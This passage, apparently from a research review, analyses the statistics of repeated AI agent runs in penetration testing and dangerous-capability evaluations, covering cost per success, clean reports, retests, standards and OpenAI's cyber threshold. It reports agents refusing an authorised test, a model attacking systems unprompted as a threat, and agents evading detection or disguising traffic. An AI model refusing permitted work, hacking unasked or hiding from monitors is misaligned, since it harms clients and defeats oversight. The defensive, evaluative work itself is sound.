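One batch of ten runs can't separate these explanations, because 3 successes in 10 fit both. An evaluator would have to repeat the batch on different days. If the counts for one pair then vary as the binomial model predicts, the prediction is wrong and the binomial interval for that pair is sound. The wider beta-binomial range is better for predicting results on a flaw that nobody has tested yet. Buran and Čadek found that on a set of maths problems and a test of tool use, allowing for overdispersion hardly changed the ranking of agents, but the usual methods substantially understated the uncertainty.

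### What a success costs

If every run costs the same and succeeds with probability p, an attacker who keeps trying needs 1/p runs on average to succeed. The expected cost per success is therefore the cost of one run divided by p. At $2 per run, that is $6.67 with a 30% success rate and $3.33 with a 60% success rate.

These figures come from *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, by Wiz Research and Irregular. Wiz sells cloud security products. The two companies built ten websites, each with a weakness modelled on a real case. In the second half of 2025, they attacked the sites with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are considerably weaker than today's models. The agents solved nine of the ten challenges, six of them for less than $1 per success. They succeeded in 30% to 60% of runs on the other three, which involved an open directory, a flaw in session handling,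 and a flaw that made the server send requests on the attacker's behalf.

Wiz Research and Irregular argue that these three should count as solved, since four or five runs at about $2 each are likely to be enough. This is clearly right at a 60% success rate, where four runs succeed at least once 97% of the time. At 30%, all five runs fail about one time in six, and a 95% chance of success takes nine runs, or $18. The cost per success is an average, so a budget set at that level will often run out before any run succeeds. The companies also don't publish the number of runs behind each rate, so the precision of the 30% and 60% figures is unknown.

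To find the open directory, the agents wrote their own lists of folder names to try instead of using a standard tool, and they failed whenever the right name was missing. Retrying gave them another chance because each run produced a new list. Giving the agent a good list from the start would probably be cheaper than retrying.

The tenth challenge required searching the public history of code repositories for leaked passwords, and no run tried this. With no successes, its cost per success can't be calculated. Ten failures at $2 each would show only that the cost is probably above about $7. When the companies told the agents to look for weaknesses across the whole domain, without naming a site, the cost per success was 2 to 2.5 times as high and the agents no longer solved all of the other nine challenges.

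The cost per success has to include what failed runs actually cost. Suppose a successful run costs $1 and a failed one $4, because the agent keeps going until it reaches its limit. At a 30% success rate, the average run costs $3.10 and each success about $10. Assuming every run costs $1 would give only $3.33 per success. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also counts recovery and review, which can cost more than the model fees when a person has to check whether the agent really got in.

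Retries also make scoring errors more likely. One agent in the web study reached a misconfigured database outside its target and took the flag from there. If such a shortcut has a 2% chance of working in each run, about 10% of five-run tests will include at least one false success.

When the goal is a list of flaws, cost per distinct flaw is a more useful measure because finding the same one again adds little. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), DeepSeek found 19 distinct bugs at $11 each. Grok found 25, but its set cost 20 times as much to find and had a lower estimated bounty value.

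### Repeating one model or mixing several

If two models cost the same and one is better at breaking into a particular server, it is always best to use all of a fixed number of independent runs on the better one. Mixing models can work better when there are several targets and the models are good at different ones. For example, model A might succeed 90% of the time on the first target and 10% on the second, model B 10% and 90%, and model C 70% and 10%.

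| Two runs | First target | Second target | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A twice | 99% | 19% | 59% |
| A and B | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| A and C | 97% | 19% | 58% |

Adding B helps a lot, although B is no better than A on average. Adding C doesn't help, because C and A do poorly on the same target. Mixing models is also a sensible precaution when nobody knows which model suits a target, or when one provider might have an outage.

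Price can matter more than variety. Ten runs of a model that costs $1 per run and succeeds 20% of the time have an 89% chance of getting in at least once. That is better than spending the same $10 on one run of a model with a 60% success rate. However, if the cheaper model never succeeds on that target, the ten runs are wasted.

Both effects contribute to a result in *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, which compared the cost of reaching an 80% chance of finding at least 45 of the 50 flaws. Repeated scans with the model that found the most flaws in a single pass (26.7 on average) cost $41, while scans with a mix of cheap models cost less than $1. The two approaches differ in both the price and variety of models, so the comparison doesn't show how much mixing models contributed. Repeated scans with only the best cheap model would have helped separate the effect of variety from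 that of price.

HoF-Bench separates the effects better, though it comes from the same company, uses flaws that AISLE's own system discovered, and tells the models which files to examine. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, found 65 of the 95 flaws in four passes. One pass from each of the four leading models found 68 between them, on average. Using four models instead of one therefore added about three flaws, and perhaps slightly fewer in practice, because the researchers picked the four after seeing their results. Twelve passes split among three cheap models found 70 flaws for $66, compared with $128 for Luna's four passes. Much of the saving came from the low price of each pass.

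The choice of flaws also made the ICML study's target of 45 out of 50, or 90%, easier to reach. On HoF-Bench, over 80 passes through the whole set, all ten models together found 85 of 95 flaws, one flaw short of 90%.

Mixing models helps only if they fail on different challenges. In the Wiz and Irregular study, all three models solved the same nine challenges and failed the tenth, so combining them would not have solved any more.

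## Can an organisation rely on an AI test of its own systems?

If an AI agent's penetration test finds no flaws, the system may be secure, or that run may have missed its flaws. Which is more likely depends on the agent's detection rate, the probability that one run finds a given flaw if it exists.

### What a clean report proves

Suppose 100 companies each have a 50% chance of a certain flaw in their login page, and an agent detects that flaw in half of its runs. About 50 companies have the flaw, and if each is tested once, the agent misses it at about 25 of them. The other 50 get clean reports too. So about 25 of the 75 clean reports are wrong, and a company with a clean report still has about a 33% chance of having the flaw.

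Bayes' rule gives the general answer. If f is the chance of a flaw before testing, d is the detection rate and k is the number of independent clean runs, the chance that the flaw is there is:

f × (1 − d)^k / (f × (1 − d)^k + 1 − f)

The table starts from a 50% chance.

| Detection rate per run | After 1 clean run | After 3 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% | 0.8% | Under 0.1% |
| 50% | 33% | 11% | 3% |
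| 10% | 47% | 42% | 37% |
| 90% for half of such flaws, 10% for the rest | 33% | 27% | 23% |

The last row also has an average detection rate of 50%, so one clean run provides as much evidence as it does in the second row. Further clean runs add much less, because a flaw that several runs have missed is probably hard to find. This row is probably closer to real tests, since agents tend to keep finding the same easy flaws.

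Real detection rates can be low. Claude Code's was 45% in Ethiack's tests, and o3's was 8% on Heelan's Linux flaw.

A company can estimate how often an AI agent would find flaws in its systems by planting some in a copy and counting the runs in which the agent finds them. The result applies only to flaws like the planted ones.

A company's confidence after a clean run may also come more from what it knew beforehand than from the test. If the chance of a flaw was 10% before the test, and the test finds such a flaw half the time, one clean run lowers that chance to about 5%.

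### Runs that barely tested the system

An AI test sometimes finds no vulnerabilities because the agent hardly started. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several agents test a university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers come from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Gray Swan AI, an AI security company, and OpenAI partly funded the work.

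The professionals found 49 distinct flaws. Claude Code and an agent called MAPTA refused the task, and a third agent, Incalmo, got stuck in early reconnaissance, so all three finished with no findings. OpenAI's Codex stopped within 20 minutes, with four valid findings. A client who saw only an empty list of findings could have concluded that the network was secure when the agent had refused to test it.

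Even when a report lists findings, it may not show that the agent hardly examined some areas. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, often moved on from a machine once it had found something there. In one case, it reported minor web misconfigurations but missed a flaw that let an attacker run commands on a Windows machine. Eight of the ten professionals found that flaw.

Noumi and colleagues count a partial scan as a false negative if it is presented as complete. They recommend reserving 5% to 10% of the budget so that the agent can always report what it did not cover, and labelling every type of flaw it ran out of time to test for. They also warn that when a model's provider tightens its safety filter, the resulting refusals can be mistaken for a sign that the target has become secure.

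### Testing again after a repair

Suppose an agent exploits a flaw in 60% of its runs, the company repairs the flaw, and the agent's next run fails. An agent with that success rate fails 40% of the time anyway, so one failure is weak evidence that the repair worked. The table shows how many failures in a row would have a probability below 5% if the repair did nothing.

| Success rate before the repair | Failed runs needed | Chance of that many failures if the repair did nothing | Chance if the repair cut the success rate by two-thirds |
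|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 2.6% | 41% |
| 30% | 9 | 4.0% | 39% |
| 10% | 29 | 4.7% | 37% |

The last column shows a weakness of this method. A repair may make an attack harder without preventing it, for example by blocking the most obvious approach. Four failed runs are good evidence that the success rate is no longer 60%, but they would be quite likely even if it had only fallen to 20%.

The chance that the flaw is still there also depends on how often repairs fail, so it is not the same as the 5% threshold. In the 60% example, if one repair in five does nothing and the rest work completely, the chance that the flaw remains after four failed runs is about 0.6%.

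A bigger problem is that the company may not know the original success rate. If it bought a single run and that run succeeded, the lower bound of the 95% Wilson interval is 21%, and at that rate the company would need 13 failed runs after the repair. Even if the agent succeeded in six of ten runs, the lower bound is 31%, and the company would need eight failed runs. The agent's configuration must also stay the same, because a new model version or a stricter safety filter could cause the failures instead of the repair.

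### Replaying the recorded attack

Replaying the recorded exploit is a better way to check a specific repair than running the agent again. If the harness saved the exact requests used to break in, a tester can resend them without the model, which removes the agent's random choices. If the exploit worked every time before the repair and fails afterwards, even a few failed attempts are strong evidence that the repair blocked it.

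OWASP's *Reporting*, a guide to a new standard for autonomous penetration testing, recommends re-executing every critical or high-severity finding before the report is final, recording the time and method, and marking each finding as confirmed or unconfirmed. A provider that does this already has the material for a retest.

A replay can fail for reasons unrelated to the repair. The recorded login session may have expired, someone may have deleted the test account, or the page may have a new address. The tester should therefore run the same replay against an unrepaired copy. If it fails there too, the replay is broken, and its failure is not evidence that the repair works.

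A working replay still tests only one attack. The developers may have blocked the recorded input without fixing the underlying mistake, so a differently written input gets through. They may also have repaired one page while another uses the same faulty code. Heelan's first proposed fix for the Linux flaw was similarly inadequate, since it left the flaw exploitable by another route.

Looking for variants takes new runs, preferably with a narrow brief. Lin and colleagues' hint experiment suggests that a narrow brief helps. They chose four flaws that people had found but ARTEMIS had missed, and gave the agent one attempt of up to two hours at each of five hint levels. ARTEMIS found every flaw at least once, but found a database injection only with the most detailed hints.

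Chance affected these results too, because ARTEMIS had only one attempt at each level of hint. It found one web flaw with the most detailed hints, missed it with medium ones and found it again with vague ones. The vague hints are unlikely to have helped more than the medium ones, so a narrow brief probably raises the detection rate without removing the need for several runs.

### When the findings change but the code has not

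Two Inspectra customers complained that their results had changed. Noumi and colleagues (August 2026) attribute this to ordinary sampling, since neither the code nor the model version had changed. They don't give the counts, so the size of the change is unknown. Customers of another product, Xint, have also asked about changing results, according to Leano's *FAQ* (2026), published by the company that sells Xint.

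These differences can make a trend chart misleading. Suppose a system has 20 flaws, nobody repairs any of them, and each quarterly run has a 50% chance of finding each one. On average, the first run reports ten flaws, and the second reports five of those and five others. A chart that treats missing findings as repaired would show five flaws fixed and five new ones. In the third quarter, about half of the supposedly repaired flaws would reappear.

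The total number of flaws found is also unreliable. In this example, the counts from two consecutive quarters differ by five or more about 15% of the time, so a fall from 12 to 7 would be weak evidence of improvement. If the agent almost always found some flaws and rarely found others, the totals would vary less, but they could still leave out the flaws it rarely finds.

OWASP recommends reporting trends to repeat clients, including the share of flaws they have fixed, how long the fixes took and how many flaws came back. These figures are meaningful only if the report separates flaws that were fixed from flaws that the latest run didn't find. The provider can tell them apart by replaying every open finding each quarter. It can also replay a new finding against the previous quarter's version of the system to see whether the flaw is new or earlier runs missed it.

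Test results from before and after a change of model are not directly comparable, because a better agent may report more flaws even in a system that has become safer. Running the old and new models side by side for one quarter would help show how much of the change in results comes from the agent.

For an audit, the provider can replay the recorded log to show that the report matches what the agent did. A replay doesn't show that a new run would reach the same findings, which is what many customers will understand by "reproducible". Noumi and colleagues therefore urge providers to state plainly which kind of reproducibility they offer.

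### The case for varied exploration

Leano argues that variation is a strength, because an agent that tries different inputs and visits pages in a different order may find something that a conventional scanner's fixed list of checks would miss. Leano says that at least 60% to 70% of core vulnerability scenarios recur across scans, and that the agent's route to them is mainly what changes.

The first part of the argument is sound, as Ethiack's gains from merging runs show. But this benefits only a client who pays for several runs and receives the combined findings. Because runs vary, a client who buys only one misses some of the agent's possible findings, and nobody knows which.

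Leano's figure is also hard to reconcile with the claim that every scan finds flaws such as a database injection in a login page. The article gives no data or definition for "core" scenarios. If the figure means that a typical serious flaw appears in 60% to 70% of scans, a single scan misses it 30% to 40% of the time, and three scans in a row all miss it 3% to 6% of the time.

Leano also suggests that a company can regard its security as "stable" if repeated scans find nothing. That would be reasonable for flaws the agent usually detects, but five clean scans give little reassurance about a flaw it detects in 10% of runs.

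### Human testers differ too

The ten professionals in Lin and colleagues' study also produced very different lists. Each reported between 3 and 13 valid findings, so even the most productive found only about a quarter of the 49 flaws. Most of the group found the same two flaws, but most of the other flaws appeared on only one or two people's lists.

The published totals allow a rough estimate of how much the testers' findings overlapped. The ten people made 69 valid findings covering 49 flaws, an average of 1.4 people per flaw. Eight people found the Windows flaw that ARTEMIS missed, and six found a weakness in a server management tool. The other 47 flaws had an average of 1.2 finders each. If none of those was widely shared, two testers picked at random would have about one flaw in common, and their lists would overlap by roughly 10%.

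Several features of the study probably made the overlap low. The network was very large, and each person had only about ten hours of active work, whereas most professional tests last one or two weeks. The university's staff also repaired flaws that participants reported, so anyone who started after a repair could not have found that flaw.

People also miss flaws when they all review the same small program. When researchers hired 30 web developers to review the code of an application with seven known flaws, none found all seven. More experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate, and those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones.

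These results are a reason to be cautious about a clean report from one person too. But ten people differ in skills and habits, as ten models do, so the results don't show that a human tester is as inconsistent as an agent. A fair comparison would have one person test the same system repeatedly, but that person would remember the earlier attempts.

Lin and colleagues ran two configurations of ARTEMIS only once each, so their results don't show how consistent it is. Each configuration submitted 11 findings, of which six were valid for one and nine for the other. They attribute the difference to the models' knowledge of cybersecurity, but with one run of each, it could also be chance.

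The differences between people and agents are a good reason to test with both. The two ARTEMIS configurations broke into an old server, and none of the professionals did. The professionals gave up when their browsers would not connect because of the server's outdated encryption, while ARTEMIS worked from the command line, where it could bypass the encryption check.

Repeating an agent's run is also cheaper than hiring another person. The less expensive ARTEMIS configuration cost $291 for 16 hours, while each professional received $2,000, enough for almost seven such runs. But nearly half of that configuration's findings were invalid, compared with about 3% of the professionals', so someone has to spend time checking the agent's findings. During the study, a researcher also watched every agent session and could stop it.

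Repeated runs on a live system also carry risks. Large network scans can slow or interrupt important services, and some attacks can damage data. A company can avoid much of this risk by repeating the runs on a copy with the same software, settings and access rules.

### What standards and accreditation schemes require

OWASP's *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* (2026) comes closest to dealing with repeat runs. It is still at version 0.1.0 and has 173 requirements in three tiers, with the third the most demanding. Neither the requirement titles nor the reporting guide calls for running an agent several times on the same unchanged system, though several requirements cover related problems.

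| Subject | Status | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying reported findings | Mandatory from tier 2 | Flaws that the run never reported |
| Disclosing how often the product misses flaws | Mandatory from tier 2 | Whether the rate describes one run or several combined |
| Fixing the model version and tracking changes | Mandatory from tier 2 | Variation between runs of the same version |
| Having someone independent reproduce findings | Recommended in tier 3 | Whether another run would find them |
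| Measuring detection on practice targets | Recommended in tier 3 | Performance on systems the model doesn't already know |

The rate of missed flaws is the most useful of these disclosures, because a buyer needs it to interpret a clean report. The guide calls for a separate estimate for each type of flaw. But its suggested practice targets, such as the deliberately insecure WebGoat, are well known, so an agent may do worse on a client's own software.

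*Who Watches the Robot Hacker?* (2026), an unsigned blog post, argues that the standard does not properly address the fact that an agent can find a serious flaw on Monday and miss it on Tuesday. This criticism is fair for missed flaws but less convincing for reported ones, since a reviewer can rerun an exploit however the agent found it.

The post also says that all the standard's named contributors work for Astra, which sells an autonomous testing platform. This matters to buyers, especially because vendors may assess their own products. The standard has no certification body and requires no outside audit, according to OWASP's overview of it, *APTS*.

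CREST, an industry body that accredits security companies, began accepting applications for an accreditation in AI-enabled penetration testing on 28 July 2026. Announcing the scheme for CREST, Simpson (2026) reports that 69% of penetration-testing providers already use AI and that 85% expect clients to demand more openness about its use. The scheme covers governance, human oversight and transparency. CREST expects providers to show what they use AI for, how people check it and how the findings stand up to scrutiny.

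The first ten companies have received CREST's optional accreditation for AI-enabled penetration testing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*. The announcement doesn't mention repeated runs, so a buyer should ask an accredited company how it handles them.

PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards, requires a new penetration test to confirm that the company has corrected any exploitable flaws. Version 4.0.1 doesn't specify how many attempts the new test needs when the tester's results vary. A company could therefore present a single run in which an AI agent failed to exploit the flaw, although an agent that exploits an uncorrected flaw 30% of the time would also fail in 70% of runs.

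### What a buyer should ask for

Vendors' own advice can omit the subject too. Leano (2026), in *What to Ask Every AI PenTest Vendor Before You Buy*, lists eight questions, including whether each finding comes with steps to reproduce it and how many false positives the product raises. None of them is about repeated runs. A buyer can ask the provider for:

- The number of complete runs, fixed before testing starts, and confirmation that each began without information from the others. At a detection rate of 50%, three independent runs all miss a flaw 12.5% of the time, and five all miss it 3% of the time.
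- A separate list of findings for each run and one merged list without duplicates. The merged list should state how many runs reported each finding, such as "two of five". Findings from a single run should stay on it, since many of them are real.
- The evidence for each finding, who or what confirmed it, and a replay that the buyer can use after the repair. The provider should also say how many findings it rejected as false.
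- Every run that refused, crashed, reached a limit or stopped early, with the areas and types of flaw it did not test. These runs should not count as clean.
- The dated version of the model, the version of the harness, the settings and the dates of the runs. The contract should require notice before any of the versions or settings change.
- Detection rates by type of flaw on systems that the model is unlikely to have seen, with the number of runs behind each rate. If the provider has none, the buyer can offer a copy of its own system with planted flaws.
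- For retests, the result of the replay on both the repaired and unrepaired versions, followed by several runs that look specifically for variants of the flaw.

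## What does the variation mean for judging how dangerous a model is?

Evaluators have to summarize varying runs in one figure that a developer or government can act on. They can report the average success rate, the share of tasks the model solved at least once, or the share it solved every time. The same runs can look alarming or reassuring depending on which figure they choose.

### Three summaries of the same runs

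Irregular and OpenAI worked together on the September 2026 assessment of GPT-6 Astra, which included CyScenarioBench, a suite of ten simulated multi-stage attacks. Astra's average success rate was 59%, and it solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27% and solved six, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

Irregular doesn't publish how many scenarios Astra solved every time. If all ten scenarios have equal weight, their success rates add up to about 5.9, so at most five can be 100%. The same runs therefore give a score of 59% if we average the success rates, 90% if we count scenarios solved at least once, and between 0% and 50% if we count only scenarios solved every time.

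The average estimates how often a single attempt at such an attack works. The 90% is the share of attacks that someone could complete at least once by trying as often as Irregular did. The share solved every time comes closest to what an attacker could count on in advance.

On another suite, the Atomic Challenges, Astra solved 20 of 22 short tasks at least once. It succeeded in every attempt at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but in only 52% of attempts at evasion (avoiding detection). Both unsolved tasks must therefore be evasion tasks. This weakness is not apparent from the score of 20 out of 22, but it would matter on a monitored network.

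A count of tasks solved at least once also rises with the number of attempts, and neither company states how many Astra had.

Irregular concludes that Astra can "consistently" find and exploit serious vulnerabilities. But Astra solved only 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, and the published figures don't show how often it could repeat any of those successes.

### Why one success can be enough

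An attacker can ignore failed runs and use the one that worked, or move on to another target. If a model breaks into 1% of the companies it attacks, someone who uses it to attack 1,000 companies can expect about ten victims. That holds whether every company had a 1% chance of a break-in or ten were easy to break into and the rest impossible.

This argument applies especially well to exploit development, because attackers can download widely used software and attack their own copy, where nobody sees the failures. Once they have a working exploit, they can use it on many victims without running the model again.

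In OpenAI's own tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and built a working exploit in 29 hours. Experts then found that the browser build used in the test lacked some of the released version's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to that version. Once someone has a working exploit, it matters little whether a second run would also have succeeded.

OpenAI applies the same logic from the defender's side to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. If the attacker may try n times, OpenAI counts the defence as successful only if the model gives no unsafe help in any attempt, since the attacker needs only one success.

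### What limits retries

Happe and Cito point out that retries take time and money and may alert the defenders when a test is meant to stay hidden. The same is true of a covert attack. Money is the weaker of these limits. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's hardest range cost $168, and Irregular estimates that GPT-6 Astra's cost per success is about a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's if both are priced the same per token.

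Detection can limit an attacker more. Suppose that on each run the attacker breaks in with probability p, is caught and shut out with probability d, and otherwise tries again. The chance of breaking in before being caught is then p / (p + d).

| Success rate per run | 1% chance of being caught per run | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 33% | 14% |
| 30% | 97% | 75% | 50% |
| 60% | 98% | 86% | 67% |

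An attacker with a 5% success rate per run will eventually get in if there is no risk of being caught. With a 10% chance of being caught on each run, the same attacker gets in only a third of the time, even with an unlimited budget. Reliability matters even to attackers who can retry, because a more reliable agent gives defenders fewer chances to catch it.

In the formula, detection ends the attack. A real attacker might return from another address or move on to another company, so detection may only slow the attacker down and raise the cost.

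### Which measure suits which threat

| Threat | Most useful measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developing an exploit for common software | At least one success within the attacker's budget | Failures stay private, and the exploit is reusable |
| Criminals attacking thousands of companies | Average success rate and cost per success | The average multiplied by the number of targets gives the expected number of victims |
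| Spies entering one chosen network unnoticed | Chance of success before detection | Every failed run may raise an alarm |
| Sabotage of several sites at once | Success every time | One failure can spoil the plan |
| The model attacking systems without being asked | At least one success across all its use | A popular model has a very large number of opportunities |

An agent with a 59% success rate at each of five sites would break into all five only 7% of the time, but into at least one 99% of the time.

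OpenAI counts unauthorised attacks by the model itself among the threats its safeguards must prevent. Estimating that risk also requires knowing how often the model would attempt such an attack, which tests of hacking skill don't measure.

Evaluators can avoid choosing a single measure by publishing the number of successes and attempts for every task. Readers could then estimate most of these measures themselves, although the chance of detection needs a separate test.

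### Tests with active defenders

Few tests include an active defender. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had AI agents defend simulated networks while another AI agent attacked them. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which builds such agents, and some of the others work for CYBER RANGES, which sells simulated networks.

On networks of 6 and 30 machines, the attacker captured every flag when there was no defender and none against the most effective defence. On a military-style network, it went from controlling all 16 machines to none. A company network was harder to protect, and with Claude Opus 4.6 defending it, the attacker still took over more than half as many machines as it did with no defender, though it progressed only a third as fast.

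Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues summarise this as a fall in attacker success from 41–100% to 0–55%. That summary omits a failure they also report. When a smaller model defended the company network, the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. The smaller model had detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6, but it didn't replace the stolen passwords and it locked itself out.

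These results show that active defence can greatly reduce an attacker's success, but not how likely a given run is to be detected. The defenders also hardened the machines, so part of the benefit came from fixing vulnerabilities. On the networks of 6 and 30 machines, each session lasted only an hour, and a more patient attacker might have done better. As Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues note, every execution is different, so repeated runs are needed to measure how often a defence works.

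### What success rate does OpenAI's threshold imply?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, defines a Critical level of hacking ability that triggers stricter safeguards. A model can reach this level if, without human help, it finds and builds working zero-day exploits of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A model can also reach this level by devising and carrying out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a goal.

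Neither condition states a success rate, and "many" refers to the number of systems, not runs. If the conditions are read literally, a model that succeeds once in 100 attempts against each of many systems qualifies, as does a model that never fails. The wording is therefore closest to "at least one success", with no limit on attempts.

OpenAI first acted on preliminary results. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.

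By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The evidence included benchmarks and the expert-supervised attacks on a browser and an operating system. OpenAI reports how long the successful attacks took but not how many attempts it made. Its two accounts of the operating-system attack may describe different runs, since Astra combined several flaws into an exploit in one and needed only one flaw in the other.

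OpenAI's decision is reasonable because it didn't depend on a precise success rate. A verified success proves that the model can break that target, and wrongly applying stricter safeguards usually does less harm than wrongly omitting them. This holds even though a browser and an operating system are not "many" systems and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The same small number of runs would be poor grounds for declaring a model safe.

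Official advice can also be based on a few runs. Constantin reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience after GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardest range in all 12 runs. Twelve runs are enough to support that advice, because the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 76% to 100% and the advice would be sensible at either end.

### How many attempts are behind each score?

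Even within the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI scores attempts in several ways.

| Test | What counts as success | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: 41 known flaws in a browser component | Progress combined over all attempts | 5 |
| SRE-Bench: analysing 262 compiled programs | All six objectives met | 1 and 4, reported separately |
| ExploitGym: 869 known flaws | A working exploit within a token limit | Not given in the text |
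| Sandbox Bench: 22 targets | Recovering the flag | Not given in the text |

ExploitBench has the most generous scoring of these. An agent gets full marks for a flaw if it runs its own code in any of the five attempts. Otherwise, the score counts each stage reached in at least one attempt, so it can be higher than the score for any single attempt.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but this doesn't show that it succeeds every time. A model that exploited each flaw in 60% of attempts would still get a perfect score about two-thirds of the time.

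OpenAI also built a newer version of ExploitBench from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release, reports a score of 39% on this version and treats the drop from 100% as a sign that the older test no longer distinguishes between models. Part of the drop may instead come from a difference in scoring, because OpenAI describes the newer result as a rate of code execution and doesn't mention combining results from multiple attempts.

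On SRE-Bench, according to noze, Astra solved 88% of the programs on the first attempt and 99% within four attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 56% and 69%. If Sol had a 56% chance of solving each program on every attempt, it would have solved 96% of them within four, so there must be many programs that it almost never solves.

Other developers' scores may use a different measure. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a score of 93% for Claude Opus 4.6 on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, from Anthropic's system card. That is a first-attempt rate, so it isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's five-attempt score.

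It can also be unclear what counts as one attempt. In OpenAI's browser and operating-system tests, Astra could use up to 64 subagents, which are copies of the agent that work on parts of the task. A single run with subagents can pursue many leads at once, much as repeated runs of one agent would.

### Missing a rare capability

A model with a 5% success rate fails every run of a ten-run test 60% of the time. If 1,000 people each made one attempt with that model, about 50 would succeed. OpenAI's o3 found Heelan's Linux flaw in 8% of runs, so a ten-run test would have missed this ability 43% of the time.

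Failed runs alone can rule out a rare capability only if the evaluator makes far more attempts than the attacker could. Suppose an attacker can make k attempts and has a 50% chance of at least one success. The probability that an evaluator's n runs all fail is then 0.5^(n/k), which drops below 5% once n is more than 4.3 times k. For an attacker with ten attempts, the evaluator needs 44 failed runs to rule out a 50% chance of success and 285 to rule out a 10% chance.

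Evaluators can rarely do that many long runs, so they need other evidence. Testing related tasks helps if the capability is general. If a model succeeds 5% of the time on each of 20 tasks, ten runs per task would almost certainly produce some successes. Partial progress is also evidence, since a model that regularly stops one step short of success is more worrying than one that never completes the first step.

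### Mistaking chance for progress

Tests with few attempts can also make two equally capable versions of a model look different. The news article *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports six successes for the newer version and "just 3 of 10" for the earlier one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The risk grows when a developer tests many versions and highlights the best. If five versions all had a success rate of 45% and each was run ten times, the highest score would average 6.3 successes.

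Differences between models across many tasks can be convincing even with few attempts at each task. On Sandbox Bench, Astra broke 10 of 22 targets and Sol broke one. Chance would rarely produce such a gap (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.004), but the test doesn't measure how reliably Astra breaks any one target.

### Limits on time and tokens

A model that succeeds on every run can fail on every run under a shorter time limit. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on AISI's hardest range took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so a five-hour limit would have changed its score from 12 out of 12 to zero. GPT-6 Astra's browser attack would have counted as a failure under a 24-hour limit.

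Evaluators with a fixed budget therefore have to choose between more runs and longer ones. Many short runs give a precise estimate of what the model can do quickly, but they may miss an attack that takes a day. On ExploitGym, OpenAI shows how the success rate changes with the number of tokens used, which is better than reporting a single score. But the curve stops at the maximum OpenAI allowed, and a well-funded attacker could use more tokens.

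### Can defenders recognise varied attacks?

Many security tools rely on signatures, which are stored patterns of known attacks. Erdem asks whether AI agents attack predictably enough for signatures to work. GPT-4o-mini hardly ever repeated a sequence of phases, so a signature based on one whole sequence would almost never match another run. Gemini and qwen varied less, but detecting their attacks would still require dozens of signatures.

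Some models' next steps were also hard to predict. After a step attacking the remote login, GPT-4o-mini looked around the machine 42% of the time, kept attacking the login 31% and moved to the file server 17%. Claude always looked around the machine next, as the prompt suggested.

But defenders see traffic rather than these phases, and much of the traffic was similar from run to run. The agents began by scanning the server, then usually used well-known tools for database injection and password guessing. A rule that detects any of these activities works whatever order they come in. Erdem also found that tools accounted for most of the running time, especially attempts to copy the whole database, which often hit the five-minute limit. Such long bursts of requests should be easy to notice.

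Early warning would help only if the response were automatic, since Erdem estimates that the first exploit came within 15 to 30 seconds. Each retry gives defenders another chance to detect the attack. If each run has a 20% chance of setting off an alarm, ten independent runs have an 89% chance of setting off at least one.

Erdem's study supports these conclusions only weakly, because it didn't measure detection. The target was one simple server with three planted weaknesses. The prompt named the tools and the order of attack, so the shared stages may come more from the prompt than from the models. A real attacker could ask for slower scans or less familiar tools, and Erdem cites research in which agents disguised their communications as ordinary AI tool traffic.

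Irregular's evasion tasks are a more direct test of the ability to hide. Astra succeeded in 52% of attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 51%, although Astra was clearly better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Irregular doesn't publish the number of attempts, so the true success rates could differ by several points in either direction.
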